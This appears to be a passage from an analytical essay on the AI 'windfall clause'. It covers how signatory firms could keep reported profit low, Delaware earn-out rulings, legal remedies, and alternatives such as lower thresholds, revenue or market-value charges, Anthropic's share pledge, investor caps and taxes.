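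This changes if the owners want something besides profit. Cutting the price from $1,100 to $800 attracts 600 million more customers. The cut costs the owners $180 billion without the clause, or $300 per extra customer, and $144 billion with it, or $240 per extra customer. A founder who values market share for its own sake would therefore cut the price somewhat further under the clause.

Accounting profit also differs from the pure profit of economic theory because it is calculated without deducting the return that shareholders need on their money. If they need 10% and the clause takes 20% of the profit, a data centre they finance must earn 12.5% before the clause's share is taken. The firm might therefore build fewer data centres and charge more for the limited capacity.

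### Spending the surplus

Under American accounting rules, a firm deducts most research costs from profit in the year it does the work. These include the salaries, electricity and rented computing for a training run. A data centre is an asset, so the firm spreads its cost over several years.

O'Keefe and colleagues mention unnecessary capital expenditure as a way to keep profit low, but spending on training lowers profit much faster. If a firm in the 20% bracket spends $1.2 trillion on data centres that last six years, the cost is spread over those years and its payment falls by $40 billion in each. Spending the same sum on training can reduce its payment by $240 billion at once.

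Suppose a firm would earn $2.4 trillion in profit in each of two years, with GWP at $120 trillion. In the first year, it spends all its profit above the windfall threshold on training a new model.

| Result of the training | Owed in year 1 | Owed in year 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The firm does no extra training | $250.8 billion | $250.8 billion | $501.6 billion |
| The model adds $1.32 trillion to year 2 profit | $10.8 billion | $514.8 billion | $525.6 billion |
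| The model adds nothing | $10.8 billion | $250.8 billion | $261.6 billion |

If the model succeeds, the distributor gives up $240 billion in the first year and gets an extra $264 billion in the second, a 10% return, which is the same as the owners make. In effect, the distributor has paid for a fifth of the training and received a fifth of the proceeds. If the model fails, the distributor loses $240 billion but the owners lose $960 billion, so the owners would not choose a hopeless project to avoid the clause.

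A firm can avoid payment by reinvesting if it expects a lower rate later. Suppose it knows that its current business will earn nothing in the second year. It could spend $1.2 trillion on training that returned only about $970 billion, and its owners would still do as well as if it had taken the $1.2 trillion as profit, because the clause would charge the new profit at 1% instead of 20%.

The owners may not need the firm to report large profits. If investors expect profits eventually, the share price rises and owners can sell some shares for cash. Amazon had sales of about $89 billion in 2014 and a net loss of $241 million, yet investors valued it at more than $140 billion. Its pre-tax profit reached about $69 billion a decade later, so in that case reinvestment only postponed the profit. But a ten-year delay in windfall payments would matter a great deal to someone who lost their job in the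 first year.

Nvidia's sales show how much technology companies are investing. Its data-centre revenue was about $108 billion in the three months to October 2026, an annual rate of roughly $430 billion, and its biggest customers are large technology companies. If these buyers spread the cost over six years, they charge only about $72 billion of a year's purchases against profit in the first full year of use. The other $360 billion or so reduces their profits later. This helps explain how Alphabet made $121 billion of operating income in nine months while expanding its data centres.

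Developers that rent their computing bear the cost sooner, as Anthropic's accounts show. Neither company is trying to avoid a windfall clause, since neither appears to have signed one. If a signatory published similar accounts, a distributor could not tell from them whether the signatory was avoiding the clause or just building for expected demand.

### When a windfall tax rewarded investment

The illustrative schedule gives no special relief for investment, but some windfall taxes do. In May 2022, after Russia's invasion of Ukraine pushed up energy prices, the British government announced the Energy Profits Levy on oil and gas producers. *Implications of the Energy Profits Levy for long-term UK Energy Strategy* (Walsh, Sen and Fankhauser, 2022) describes a 25% tax with an extra allowance of 80% for investment. A company that invested £1 could deduct £1.80 and save 45p of the levy. Relief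 from existing oil taxes saved it another 46p.

Stuart Adam of the Institute for Fiscal Studies said that investing £100 would cost a company only £8.75, according to City A.M.'s *Shell upholds pledge to invest in UK energy sector*. He warned that even an investment that lost a lot of money could therefore be profitable after tax.

The table compares that design with the windfall clause. It ignores interest and assumes that the firm deducts the whole investment at once. The clause column includes a 21% corporate tax and assumes that the firm cannot deduct its clause payment.

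| For every 100 invested | UK levy in 2022 | Windfall clause, 20% bracket |
|---|---|---|
| Cost to the owners | 8.75 | 59 |
| Return needed to break even at the same rates | 25 | 100 |
| Return needed if the levy has ended or the firm is back in the 1% bracket | 15 | 76 |

TaxWatch's *Investment allowances* (2023) describes the same timing problem. Companies got relief at 91% on what they invested, but would pay only 40% on their profits once the levy ended. Tax Policy Associates (2022) expected companies to bring forward planned investment, and saw a large incentive to reclassify other spending to qualify for relief.

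The government later reduced the relief. The levy rose to 35% in January 2023 and 38% in November 2024, according to *Oil and gas revenues*, a guide from the OBR, Britain's official budget forecaster. With the first increase, the government cut the investment allowance to 29%, which kept the total saving at about 91p per £1 invested. With the second, it ended that allowance, though companies could still deduct the investment itself in the first year, as Energy Voice reported. Investing £1 now saves about 84p in tax.

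The levy has raised much less than forecast. In autumn 2022 the forecaster expected it to raise £41.6 billion (Treasury answer in Parallel Parliament's *Energy*). By December 2025 it had raised just over £11 billion and was forecast to raise £8.5 billion from 2025–26 to 2030–31 (Treasury minister Tomlinson, 2025, in *Offshore Industry*). Receipts peaked at £3.6 billion in 2023–24 (HMRC, *Statistics of government revenues from UK oil and gas production September 2024*, 2024) and were £2.5 billion in 2025–26 (RSM UK, *Higher oil price drives hike in fuel duty revenues*, 2026).

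Investment relief explains only part of the shortfall, because energy prices also fell sharply from their 2022 peak. New Economics Foundation's *The windfall tax was supposed to rein in fossil fuel profits* (2023) estimated that the relief would be worth up to £18 billion to oil and gas companies over three years. But *Chancellor faces key decision on North Sea tax*, from the industry body Offshore Energies UK, argues that the levy deters investment and is speeding up the decline in production. Both could be partly right. The relief was generous to companies with large profits to deduct it from, but a company considering a twenty-year project also had to allow for a levy whose rate and end date kept changing.

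Under draft legislation explained by HMRC (2026), the replacement levy will be 35% of oil and gas revenue above set thresholds, starting by April 2030. Because it applies to revenue, a company will not be able to reduce it by investing more. Drafters of a windfall clause can take a simpler lesson from the British levy and never let a firm deduct more than it spends.

### Low prices and who gets them

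Cutting prices to gain market share is another kind of investment. If the firm raises prices again after its rivals have left, the clause applies to the later profit. If competition keeps prices low, the firm never earns that profit and the gain goes to customers.

In the pricing example, cutting the price from $1,100 to $800 costs the distributor $36 billion, but customers gain $630 billion, or $17.50 for every dollar the distributor loses. That gain is what existing customers save plus what the service is worth to new customers beyond its price.

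A dollar given to the distributor could still do more good than a dollar off the price. Suppose the value of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to a person's income. If customers have an average income of $17,500 and the distributor helps people living on $1,000 a year, its dollar does as much good as $17.50 for customers. Someone on $1,000 a year cannot buy an $800 service, so the price cut does not help them directly.

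A contract should not try to prevent low prices that are open to everyone, because they achieve part of the clause's aim even when they leave the distributor with nothing.

Special prices for owners are different because an owner can gain from them even without a clause. Suppose a company owns 27% of a signatory and buys its AI at cost. Each dollar of profit the signatory gives up saves the company a full dollar and costs it at most 27 cents as a shareholder. In the 20% bracket, the clause reduces the other shareholders' loss from 73 cents to about 58, which gives them less reason to object.

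Shareholders would have no reason to object if they all got the same deal. In his 2019 talk, O'Keefe suggested that a future company might reward shareholders with vouchers for its own services instead of money. Suppose a firm gives its owners vouchers for $100 billion of services that cost it $10 billion to provide. If it had sold those services, it would have made $90 billion of profit and owed $18 billion in the 20% bracket. The scheme works only if the owners can use the services or resell the vouchers. Some might be able to use them, since a large business that owned shares might need a great deal of AI. O'Keefe thought the clause could cover benefits other than money. The contract could do this by valuing anything that owners receive at the price the public pays and adding whatever part of that price they didn't pay to the firm's profit.

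### Paying the insiders

Wages and bonuses reduce profit like any other cost. If a firm with $2.4 trillion of profit paid its 10,000 most senior staff an extra $50 million each, its profit would fall by $500 billion and its windfall payment by $100 billion. Shareholders would bear the other $400 billion, so they would normally refuse.

Directors might begin to run firms for insiders, without meaningful accountability to shareholders. O'Keefe considered this a more likely failure than a world in which money no longer mattered. Shareholders can usually vote out or sue directors who do this, but O'Keefe noted that these remedies depend on the rule of law. If the founders control most of the votes, other shareholders may also be unable to vote directors out.

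The incentive to take profit as pay is strongest when the staff and the shareholders are the same people. At the top US federal tax rates, a dollar of profit paid as a dividend leaves the shareholder about 60 cents after corporate and personal tax, and a dollar spent on salary leaves the employee about the same. In the clause's 20% bracket, the shareholder keeps only 45 cents of the dividend, while the salary is unaffected. An employee who owned the firm would therefore gain 15 cents on every dollar by taking it as pay.

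Shares granted to staff early weaken the clause less. The company normally records their cost as their value when it grants them, however much they are worth later. Mark Zuckerberg gained $5.3 billion on his 2005 options, but they never reduced Facebook's reported profit by anything like that amount. Staff who own shares also receive their part of the profit after the firm has paid the distributor, as other shareholders do. Shares granted during a windfall reduce profit more, because they are already worth a lot and their full value counts as a cost.

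High pay can simply reflect competition for researchers, and governments tax it. But it leaves the money with a few very rich people, one of the problems the clause is meant to address. American tax law already lets a public company deduct no more than $1 million a year in pay for each of its top executives. A windfall clause could set a limit for every employee of, say, $10 million a year. The firm could pay more, but the excess would still count as profit.

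### What courts do with similar promises

Disputes over *earn-outs* show how courts might treat a signatory that keeps its profit low. An earn-out is a later payment that the buyer of a company owes the sellers if the business reaches an agreed result. Like a signatory, the buyer controls the business and saves money if the business falls short.

In one Delaware case, the defence contractor QinetiQ bought a cyber technology company for $40 million and promised up to $40 million more if revenue reached a certain level. The contract barred it from diverting or deferring revenue "with the intent of reducing or limiting the Earn-Out Payment". Revenue fell short, and the sellers sued. They argued that QinetiQ broke the contract if it merely knew its actions would reduce the payment.

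The Delaware Supreme Court rejected that argument in *Lazard Technology Partners, LLC v. QinetiQ North America Operations LLC* (Strine, 2015). The sellers had to prove that QinetiQ acted at least partly to avoid the payment, and they had not done so. During negotiations they had asked for contractual commitments to provide enough capital, recruit enough staff and bid for new contracts, but QinetiQ had refused them all. The court would not use the general duty of good faith to give the sellers protections they had failed to negotiate.

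A distributor with a similar contract would have to prove that a signatory had chosen a training run, a price cut or a bonus partly to reduce its payment. The signatory could nearly always give another reason, and that reason would often be true.

More specific duties worked better against Johnson & Johnson. In 2019 the company agreed to buy Auris Health, which made surgical robots, for $3.4 billion and up to $2.35 billion more if the robots reached ten milestones. The contract required Johnson & Johnson to put as much effort into the robots as it usually gave its own "priority medical device products". *Delaware Supreme Court's Earnout Decision Reinforces Primacy of Contract* (Holmes, Halper and colleagues, 2026) describes how Johnson & Johnson instead made one Auris robot compete with its own robot project, combined the two and dropped staff rewards for reaching some of the milestones.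 It paid none of the $2.35 billion.

In 2024 a Delaware trial court awarded the sellers more than $1 billion for breach of contract and fraud. It compared how Johnson & Johnson treated the Auris robot with how it treated Velys, its own orthopaedic robot, and found that the company had not made the effort it promised. In January 2026 the state's Supreme Court upheld most of the decision. The contract let Johnson & Johnson consider ten business factors when deciding how much effort to make. But the Supreme Court held that the company could not use those factors to give the milestones low priority whenever profitability or other business concerns favoured doing so (LeGrow, 2026, *Johnson & Johnson v. Fortis Advisors LLC*).

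The sellers lost on appeal over the first milestone for that robot. The contract required one kind of regulatory clearance, but the regulator then insisted on another. The trial court had used the duty of good faith to treat the two as equivalent, but the Supreme Court held that the parties could have foreseen the change and provided for it. About $300 million of the award depended on that milestone, according to Weinstein, Richter and colleagues in *Drafting Guidance from Delaware Supreme Court on Earnouts, Efforts Obligations, and Fraud*. The final judgment was about $811 million, according to Selendy Gay (2026), the sellers' law firm.

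This ruling weakens one of the protections in the 2020 report. O'Keefe and colleagues list breach of the duty of good faith among the claims a distributor could bring if a signatory moved profit to related companies. Delaware courts use that duty to fill gaps in a contract only when the parties could not have anticipated an event, or when one side abuses discretion the contract gives it. A distributor would struggle to argue that deliberately low profits were unforeseeable, because the report that proposed the clause warned about them.

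Copying the Johnson & Johnson contract would not be enough either. In that case, the court could compare two robots, but the first firm to earn a windfall would have no similar business to serve as a comparison. A general duty to seek profit would also be perverse, because the distributor, a body meant to help the poor, might have to sue a company for charging too little. Specific rules on discounts for owners, payments in kind and very high pay would be easier to enforce and would not affect ordinary prices.

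### Remedies for a breach

Even with good rules, a signatory might decide that breaking them was worth the risk. Suppose it secretly gives its owners $300 billion of benefits that should count as profit, and so avoids paying $60 billion. If the distributor has a 30% chance of proving this, and the court awards only the missing $60 billion, the firm's expected cost is $18 billion plus legal fees. To remove the incentive, damages would have to be more than three times what the firm saved, and a court would probably strike out a contract term setting them that high as a penalty.

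The law student who examined the clause under English law expects a rational developer to break it for this kind of reason. To make breaches easier to prove, the student suggests regular disclosure and a list of actions that would automatically entitle the distributor to sue.

A court can also order a party to carry out its contract, a remedy called *specific performance*. English courts do this only when damages would be inadequate, and they may decide that damages are adequate for a promise to pay money. They will not order it for a promise of a gift, or if it would force the firm to break a contract with an innocent third party. A signatory that had agreed to supply a partner cheaply for twenty years might therefore be able to keep doing so.

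O'Keefe and colleagues propose choosing courts with wide reach and reliable enforcement, and giving the distributor access to any AI that could help the signatory in a lawsuit. This access matters because the signatory would have far more resources than the distributor. A firm that owed $250.8 billion could reasonably spend $5 billion a year on its defence if this improved its chance of escaping payment by just over two percentage points. In the 2019 talk, O'Keefe also asked whether developers could design AI systems to obey the law whatever their operators told them. Such a system might refuse to help hide the benefits.

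The most useful proposed remedy for low profits is to give the distributor shares in the signatory. If the signatory reinvested its surplus successfully, those shares would rise in value. If it gave all its shareholders vouchers for its services, the distributor would receive some and could pass them on to people who needed the services. The distributor could also sue over excessive pay, since the directors would owe it the same duties as any other shareholder. English courts are more willing to order a company to hand over shares than money, because they regard some shares as impossible to replace.

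## Other measures and lower thresholds

Giving the distributor shares is one possible change to the design. O'Keefe and colleagues also mention different thresholds, a charge on market value and a cap on investors' earnings. They hoped later versions would create obligations "neither too likely nor too unlikely". Lowering the thresholds is the easiest way to make large payments more likely.

### Thresholds ten times lower

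Suppose the 1%, 20% and 50% rates began at profits of 0.01%, 0.1% and 1% of GWP. With GWP at $120 trillion, a firm would owe money once its profit passed $12 billion, and the 20% rate would start at $120 billion.

| Annual profit | Owed under the original schedule | Owed under the lowered schedule |
|---|---|---|
| $60 billion | Nothing | $0.5 billion |
| $120 billion | Nothing | $1.1 billion |
| $240 billion | $1.2 billion | $25.1 billion |
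| $1.2 trillion | $10.8 billion | $217.1 billion |
| $2.4 trillion | $250.8 billion | $817.1 billion |

The five companies that have passed the original first threshold would together have owed about $41 billion, instead of $1.8 billion, on the annual profits listed earlier. Nvidia alone would owe about $37 billion for the financial year ending in January 2027 if its profit is what its forecasts imply.

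These companies have little reason to sign. Signing a clause costs little when payment is unlikely and far off, but Nvidia would owe 12% of this year's profit. Its board would have to justify giving that money away in return for goodwill while rival chipmakers kept all of their profits.

The laboratories are still far from owing anything. Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter of 2026 but an operating loss of $567 million in the third, on revenue of $17.0 billion, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). If it eventually kept 40% of its revenue as profit, it would need sales of $300 billion a year to reach the lowered 20% bracket. That is ambitious, but the company is already planning for revenue on that scale, because it needs hundreds of billions of dollars a year to recoup what it has agreed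 to spend on computing, as *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* (Williams, 2026) points out.

Suppose a laboratory has a one in four chance of earning $240 billion a year, starting in ten years. At a 10% discount rate, the original schedule would cost it $1.3 billion in present value, and the lowered one about $27 billion. ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026) reports that investors valued Anthropic at $1.75 trillion after its first day of trading. The lowered schedule would cost about 1.5% of that amount, which a board that believed in sharing could probably defend.

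So the lowered schedule might suit laboratories but not their suppliers. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest adjusting the terms to a firm's position when it signs, which would let a chipmaker keep the original thresholds. But the chipmaker would then owe $1.2 billion on the same profit for which the laboratory owed $25 billion, and the laboratory's shareholders would probably object.

Lower thresholds also make it urgent to settle the definition of profit. Alphabet would already have owed about $25 billion on its pre-tax profit for the first nine months of 2026, and all but about $1 billion of that would have come from gains on its shares in other companies.

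### Charging revenue

A firm can reduce its profit by spending more, but spending does not change its revenue. If a windfall clause were based on revenue, bonuses, training runs, interest and write-downs would not affect what the firm owed. Revenue is also less sensitive to odd accounting results, such as Anthropic's huge net loss for the first half of 2026. The company's cash flow was positive by $3.9 billion over the same months, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

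The best evidence on avoidance comes from Pakistan, where companies owed either a tax on profit or a tax on turnover (total sales), whichever was larger. Michael Best and co-authors (2015) examined company tax returns from the late 2000s, when the main rates were 35% of profit and, in most years, 0.5% of turnover. At those rates, the two taxes are equal when profit is 1.43% of sales. A company with a higher margin saves 35 rupees in tax for every 100 rupees of costs it invents, while a company with a lower margin saves nothing because it is taxed on its sales.

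Many companies reported margins very close to 1.43%, as would be expected if they were inventing costs. Best and co-authors estimated from the size of that cluster that taxing turnover reduced evasion by up to 60–70% of corporate income. Using a model, they estimated that switching from a profit tax to a turnover tax would raise 74% more revenue without reducing companies' total profits.

A large American AI company would probably respond less than the Pakistani companies did, because Richmond found no sign that American firms hid profit from a similar tax. The Pakistani companies were also mostly exaggerating their costs, whereas $1 trillion that a signatory spent on training would be a real cost.

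Revenue is a poor measure of what a firm can afford. Nvidia forecasts sales of about $720 billion in the year to January 2028, roughly what Walmart sells now. A 1% charge on revenue above $120 billion would cost each of them $6 billion. That is 1.25% of the operating profit Nvidia would make at its latest margin, but about a fifth of Walmart's. An AI developer in a price war would have margins as thin as Walmart's or thinner.

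A revenue charge can also raise prices, which a profit charge need not do. In the earlier example of an AI service that costs $200 per customer to run, the most profitable price is $1,100. A 10% charge on revenue raises it to about $1,111. If the service cost $1,000 per customer to run, the same charge would raise the most profitable price from $1,500 to about $1,556. The price increase is therefore small for software that costs almost nothing to run, and larger for services that use a lot of computing.

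Firms would find new ways to avoid a charge based on revenue. If a laboratory sells $1 trillion of services and buys $600 billion of chips from another company, the two have $1.6 trillion of revenue between them. If they merge, the chip sales disappear from the consolidated accounts, leaving $1 trillion. A laboratory that sells through a cloud company might also arrange the contract so that it records only its share of the price as revenue.

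A compromise based on Pakistan's rule would charge a signatory the larger of the usual payment on profit and a small percentage of revenue. A firm with $3 trillion of sales and $2.9 trillion of costs owes nothing under the original schedule. With a minimum of 1% of revenue above $120 billion, it would owe $28.8 billion, or 29% of its profit. The firm could afford this, and it could not reduce the bill to zero by spending more. But the minimum would also apply in a year when the firm made a loss, so the contract would have to let it defer payment.

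### Charging market value

O'Keefe and colleagues call a schedule based on market value "especially promising", because a firm can't easily lower its value without upsetting its shareholders. Managers who own shares would also lose money.

A threshold based on market value would also bring money earlier, because investors pay today for profits they expect later. A firm at the windfall threshold might be worth about $19 trillion. If investors were certain that a laboratory would be worth that much in five years, and wanted a return of 10% a year, they would value it at nearly $12 trillion now. The distributor could then start work before AI had displaced most of the people it was meant to help.

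O'Keefe and colleagues concede the drawback that a firm might have to pay when it had no profit. A yearly charge of 1% on Anthropic's first-day value would be $17.5 billion, more than its revenue in the third quarter. The company could raise the money by selling new shares, or give new shares to the distributor instead. If a company is worth 20 times its after-tax profit, a 1% charge takes a fifth of that profit every year.

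Share prices also move quickly. Nvidia's market value passed $5 trillion in October 2025, but ABC News put it at $3.6 trillion on 19 November 2026. Anthropic's market value was $2.01 trillion when trading in its shares opened that same day, and about $250 billion lower at the close. A contract could use the average market value over several months, but during a bubble it would still collect money that the firm might badly need afterwards.

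Firms could also avoid a threshold based on market value, though by different methods. A company could stay private, leaving no market price to measure, or split itself in two. It could pay a $500 billion dividend, which would lower its market value by about that much without making its owners poorer. It could also raise money through debt instead of shares. Counting debt as well as shares would deal with borrowing, but not with the other methods.

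### Shares that arrive with the windfall

Instead of paying cash each year, a signatory could give the distributor *contingent convertible bonds*. Banks issue bonds of this kind that turn into shares when the bank is in trouble. In the version O'Keefe and colleagues describe, the bonds turn into shares only when the firm earns a windfall.

Suppose a firm has 900 million shares and gives the distributor bonds that convert into 100 million new shares if profits pass 1% of GWP. The distributor gets nothing unless that happens. Once the bonds convert, it owns 10% of the company, and the other owners' part of every future dividend shrinks by a tenth. The firm doesn't need to raise any cash.

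Written that way, though, the contract breaks one of the 2020 report's requirements, because the obligation jumps. At a profit of just over $1.2 trillion, conversion would take about $1.9 trillion of value from the existing owners at once. Profit would have to rise by another 11% to make up their loss, so they would have a strong reason to keep profit just below the threshold. Ten smaller bonds could fix this, with each converting into 1% of the company at successive steps of 0.1% of GWP. The owners would then gain more from reaching each step than they lost to the conversion.

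Conversion is also permanent, while a windfall may last only a year, so it would be sensible to require that profit averaged over three years exceed the threshold. Until conversion, the distributor still depends on measured profit, which a signatory can keep low by any of the methods already described.

OpenAI has a similar arrangement, under which its nonprofit parent, the OpenAI Foundation, could receive more shares depending on the share price instead of profit. When the company reorganised in October 2025, the foundation received about 26% of it. OpenAI says the foundation also received a warrant that entitles it to more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years.

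### Shares given away now

The simplest alternative has no threshold. Before its 2004 public offering, Google said it would contribute about 1% of its equity and profits to a foundation, and O'Keefe and colleagues report that it did so in 2005. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (October 2026) commits 5% of the company's shares to a new Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, subject to stockholder approval. The board may add 2% for every 50% rise in the company's value above a baseline. Possible uses include large donations to nonprofits and direct payments to particular groups of people, but the announcement rules out lobbying and political giving.

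The company's share-sale filing has more detail, which Token Runner's *Five Percent, If* (2026) quotes:

- Anthropic has contributed 846,840,960 shares. The filing does not mention a stockholder vote.
- The first extra 2% becomes possible when the share price is 50% above the initial offering price. The price must close above that level on at least 90 of the previous 120 trading days.
- Anthropic's board decides what the fund does with its shares until it approves another arrangement.

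According to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the shares have the same rights as ordinary shares, except that they carry no votes, as O'Keefe and colleagues would want.

The more important difference from a windfall clause is that Anthropic owns the fund. A distributor is an outside party that can sue a signatory for payment, but a subsidiary is unlikely to sue its parent. Until the shares leave the fund, the other shareholders have given up nothing, because they still own the fund's assets through Anthropic. The company doesn't count those shares as outstanding for accounting purposes. Anthropic says it chose this form to be flexible about how it gives, and that it will publish the fund's governance in the coming months. If it gives control to independent trustees, this objection will mostly no longer apply.

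OpenAI's 2026 policy paper, *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age*, is less definite. It suggests a public wealth fund that would invest in AI companies and in firms that use AI, and could pay the returns to citizens. It leaves governments and companies to work out where the money would come from.

### What the pledge is worth

Anthropic's pledged shares were worth about $70 billion at the offering price of $83 and $82 billion at the first day's closing price of $97.17. The company would currently owe nothing under either the original schedule or the lowered one. To owe $82 billion under the original schedule, a signatory would have to earn $1.56 trillion in a year, although it would then owe a similar sum every year its profit stayed that high.

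A fairer comparison looks ahead. Suppose Anthropic's value grows by 10% a year for five years, and investors then pay 20 times its after-tax profit. Its pre-tax profit would be about $178 billion. If GWP had grown by 5% a year from $120 trillion, the company would owe:

- about $250 million a year under the original schedule;
- about $6.4 billion a year under the lowered one.

A 5% stake would entitle its holder to about $7 billion of that year's after-tax profit, though not necessarily in cash. At this level of profit, the pledge would give about as much as the lowered schedule and nearly 30 times as much as the original.

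The pledge could also grow with a real windfall. A company at the windfall threshold might be worth $14 trillion to $24 trillion, or 9 to 16 times Anthropic's value at the offering price. By then the share price would have passed five or six milestones. If the board had added the full 2% each time, and the company had issued no other new shares, the fund would own about 14% to 16% of the company, worth between $2 trillion and $4 trillion. The original schedule would charge such a company only $10.8 billion a year. But the board could add nothing, and shareholders would press it hardest to do that during a windfall.

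### Capping what investors earn

In 2019 OpenAI capped its first investors' returns at 100 times what they had put in. Somebody who invested $10 million could receive at most $1 billion, and any further returns would go to the nonprofit. O'Keefe and colleagues think a cap has one advantage over their own schedule because it acts directly on the few people a windfall would make richest.

A cap of 100 times the original investment is very high for a company that has raised a lot of money. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's total at $141 billion. Under the same cap, its investors could collect $14.1 trillion before any profit went to anyone else. OpenAI expected to give later investors lower multiples, which would reduce the total, but no such multiple is tied to the size of the world economy.

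The cap also gives investors worse incentives, because once they reach it they keep nothing from further profit, as with Bostrom's ceiling. They would then prefer the company to pay its staff more or take no risks at all. O'Keefe and colleagues note that a cap would leave a class of shareholders who could never receive another dividend. OpenAI abandoned its cap in its 2025 reorganisation and gave its investors ordinary shares, which shows that a promise of this kind is reliable only to the extent that its beneficiary can refuse a change.

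### A tax instead

A tax does not require firms to sign up, so it would apply to Nvidia. It would also apply to all competitors in a country, so no firm would fall behind by sharing its profits.

O'Keefe and colleagues reply that governments spend taxes mostly at home. Foreign aid has long made up about 1% of US federal spending, and 1% of the $504 billion in tax on a $2.4 trillion profit is $5 billion. The distributor could spend the firm's whole clause payment of $250.8 billion abroad. Public funds have the same limit. Norway's oil fund, worth over $1 trillion when the 2020 report came out, exists for present and future Norwegians.

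Other countries can't easily collect the tax themselves. Tax treaties generally let a country tax a foreign company's profits only if the company has a physical presence there (Saadoun, 2026, *Taxing Tech in Age of AI Could Fund Human Rights*). Facebook, for example, has some 65 million users in Bangladesh but no office there. Dozens of governments are negotiating a United Nations treaty that could change this, and they might adopt it in 2027. African countries have proposed letting governments tax companies where payments and market engagement take place. But the United States, where most leading AI companies are based, has walked out of the talks.

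The companies have suggested higher taxes. In June 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that a universal basic income could be financed by taxing "relevant companies" or raising the capital gains tax (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI's policy paper raises the possibility of higher taxes on capital gains and corporate income, and of taxes related to automated labour. Neither company would have to pay anything under these proposals unless a legislature acted, and both could still lobby over the details.

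A company could sign a clause in the meantime, and O'Keefe and colleagues would let a fair global tax replace the payments later. They also argue that a firm with a windfall would face pressure for heavy taxes or expropriation anyway, so a clause that replaced such a tax would cost the firm nothing extra and would look better. A loose precedent is Union Minière, a mining company in the Belgian Congo that made huge profits from uranium during the development of the atomic bomb. In 1946, worried about criticism and nationalisation, it offered the colonial government money for social welfare. The governor declined, to avoid drawing attention to the size of the profits.

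The argument is more convincing for the firm than for its home government. If the clause replaces a national tax, money that would have gone to that country's citizens goes to the rest of the world instead, and the government may well tax the firm too.

The best combination for a laboratory is probably to give an independent distributor a modest block of shares now and to adopt the lowered profit schedule. The shares have value even if the firm never reports a large profit. If it does, it pays a rising percentage of that profit under the schedule. Only a tax can reach companies that won't sign. The table applies each measure to Anthropic as it stood in November 2026.

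| Measure | When it pays | What Anthropic would owe now | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit, original schedule | Above 0.1% of GWP, mostly above 1% | Nothing | Few firms may ever owe much |
| Profit, thresholds ten times lower | Above 0.01% of GWP, mostly above 0.1% | Nothing | The most profitable firms won't sign |
| Revenue, 1% above 0.1% of GWP | When sales are large, even without profit | Nothing | Hits low-margin firms hardest and rewards mergers with suppliers |
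| Market value, 1% a year | When investors expect large profits | $17.5 billion | A firm without profit must sell or give shares |
| Bonds that convert into shares | Once profit passes a threshold | Nothing | A single large conversion rewards staying below the threshold |
| 5% of shares given now | At once, if the shares leave the firm's control | Shares worth $82 billion | The firm may keep control of them |
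| Returns capped at 100 times | After investors reach the cap | Nothing until they have received $14.1 trillion | Investors gain nothing from further profit |
| Tax | When a legislature acts | Whatever the law sets | The money mostly stays in one country |
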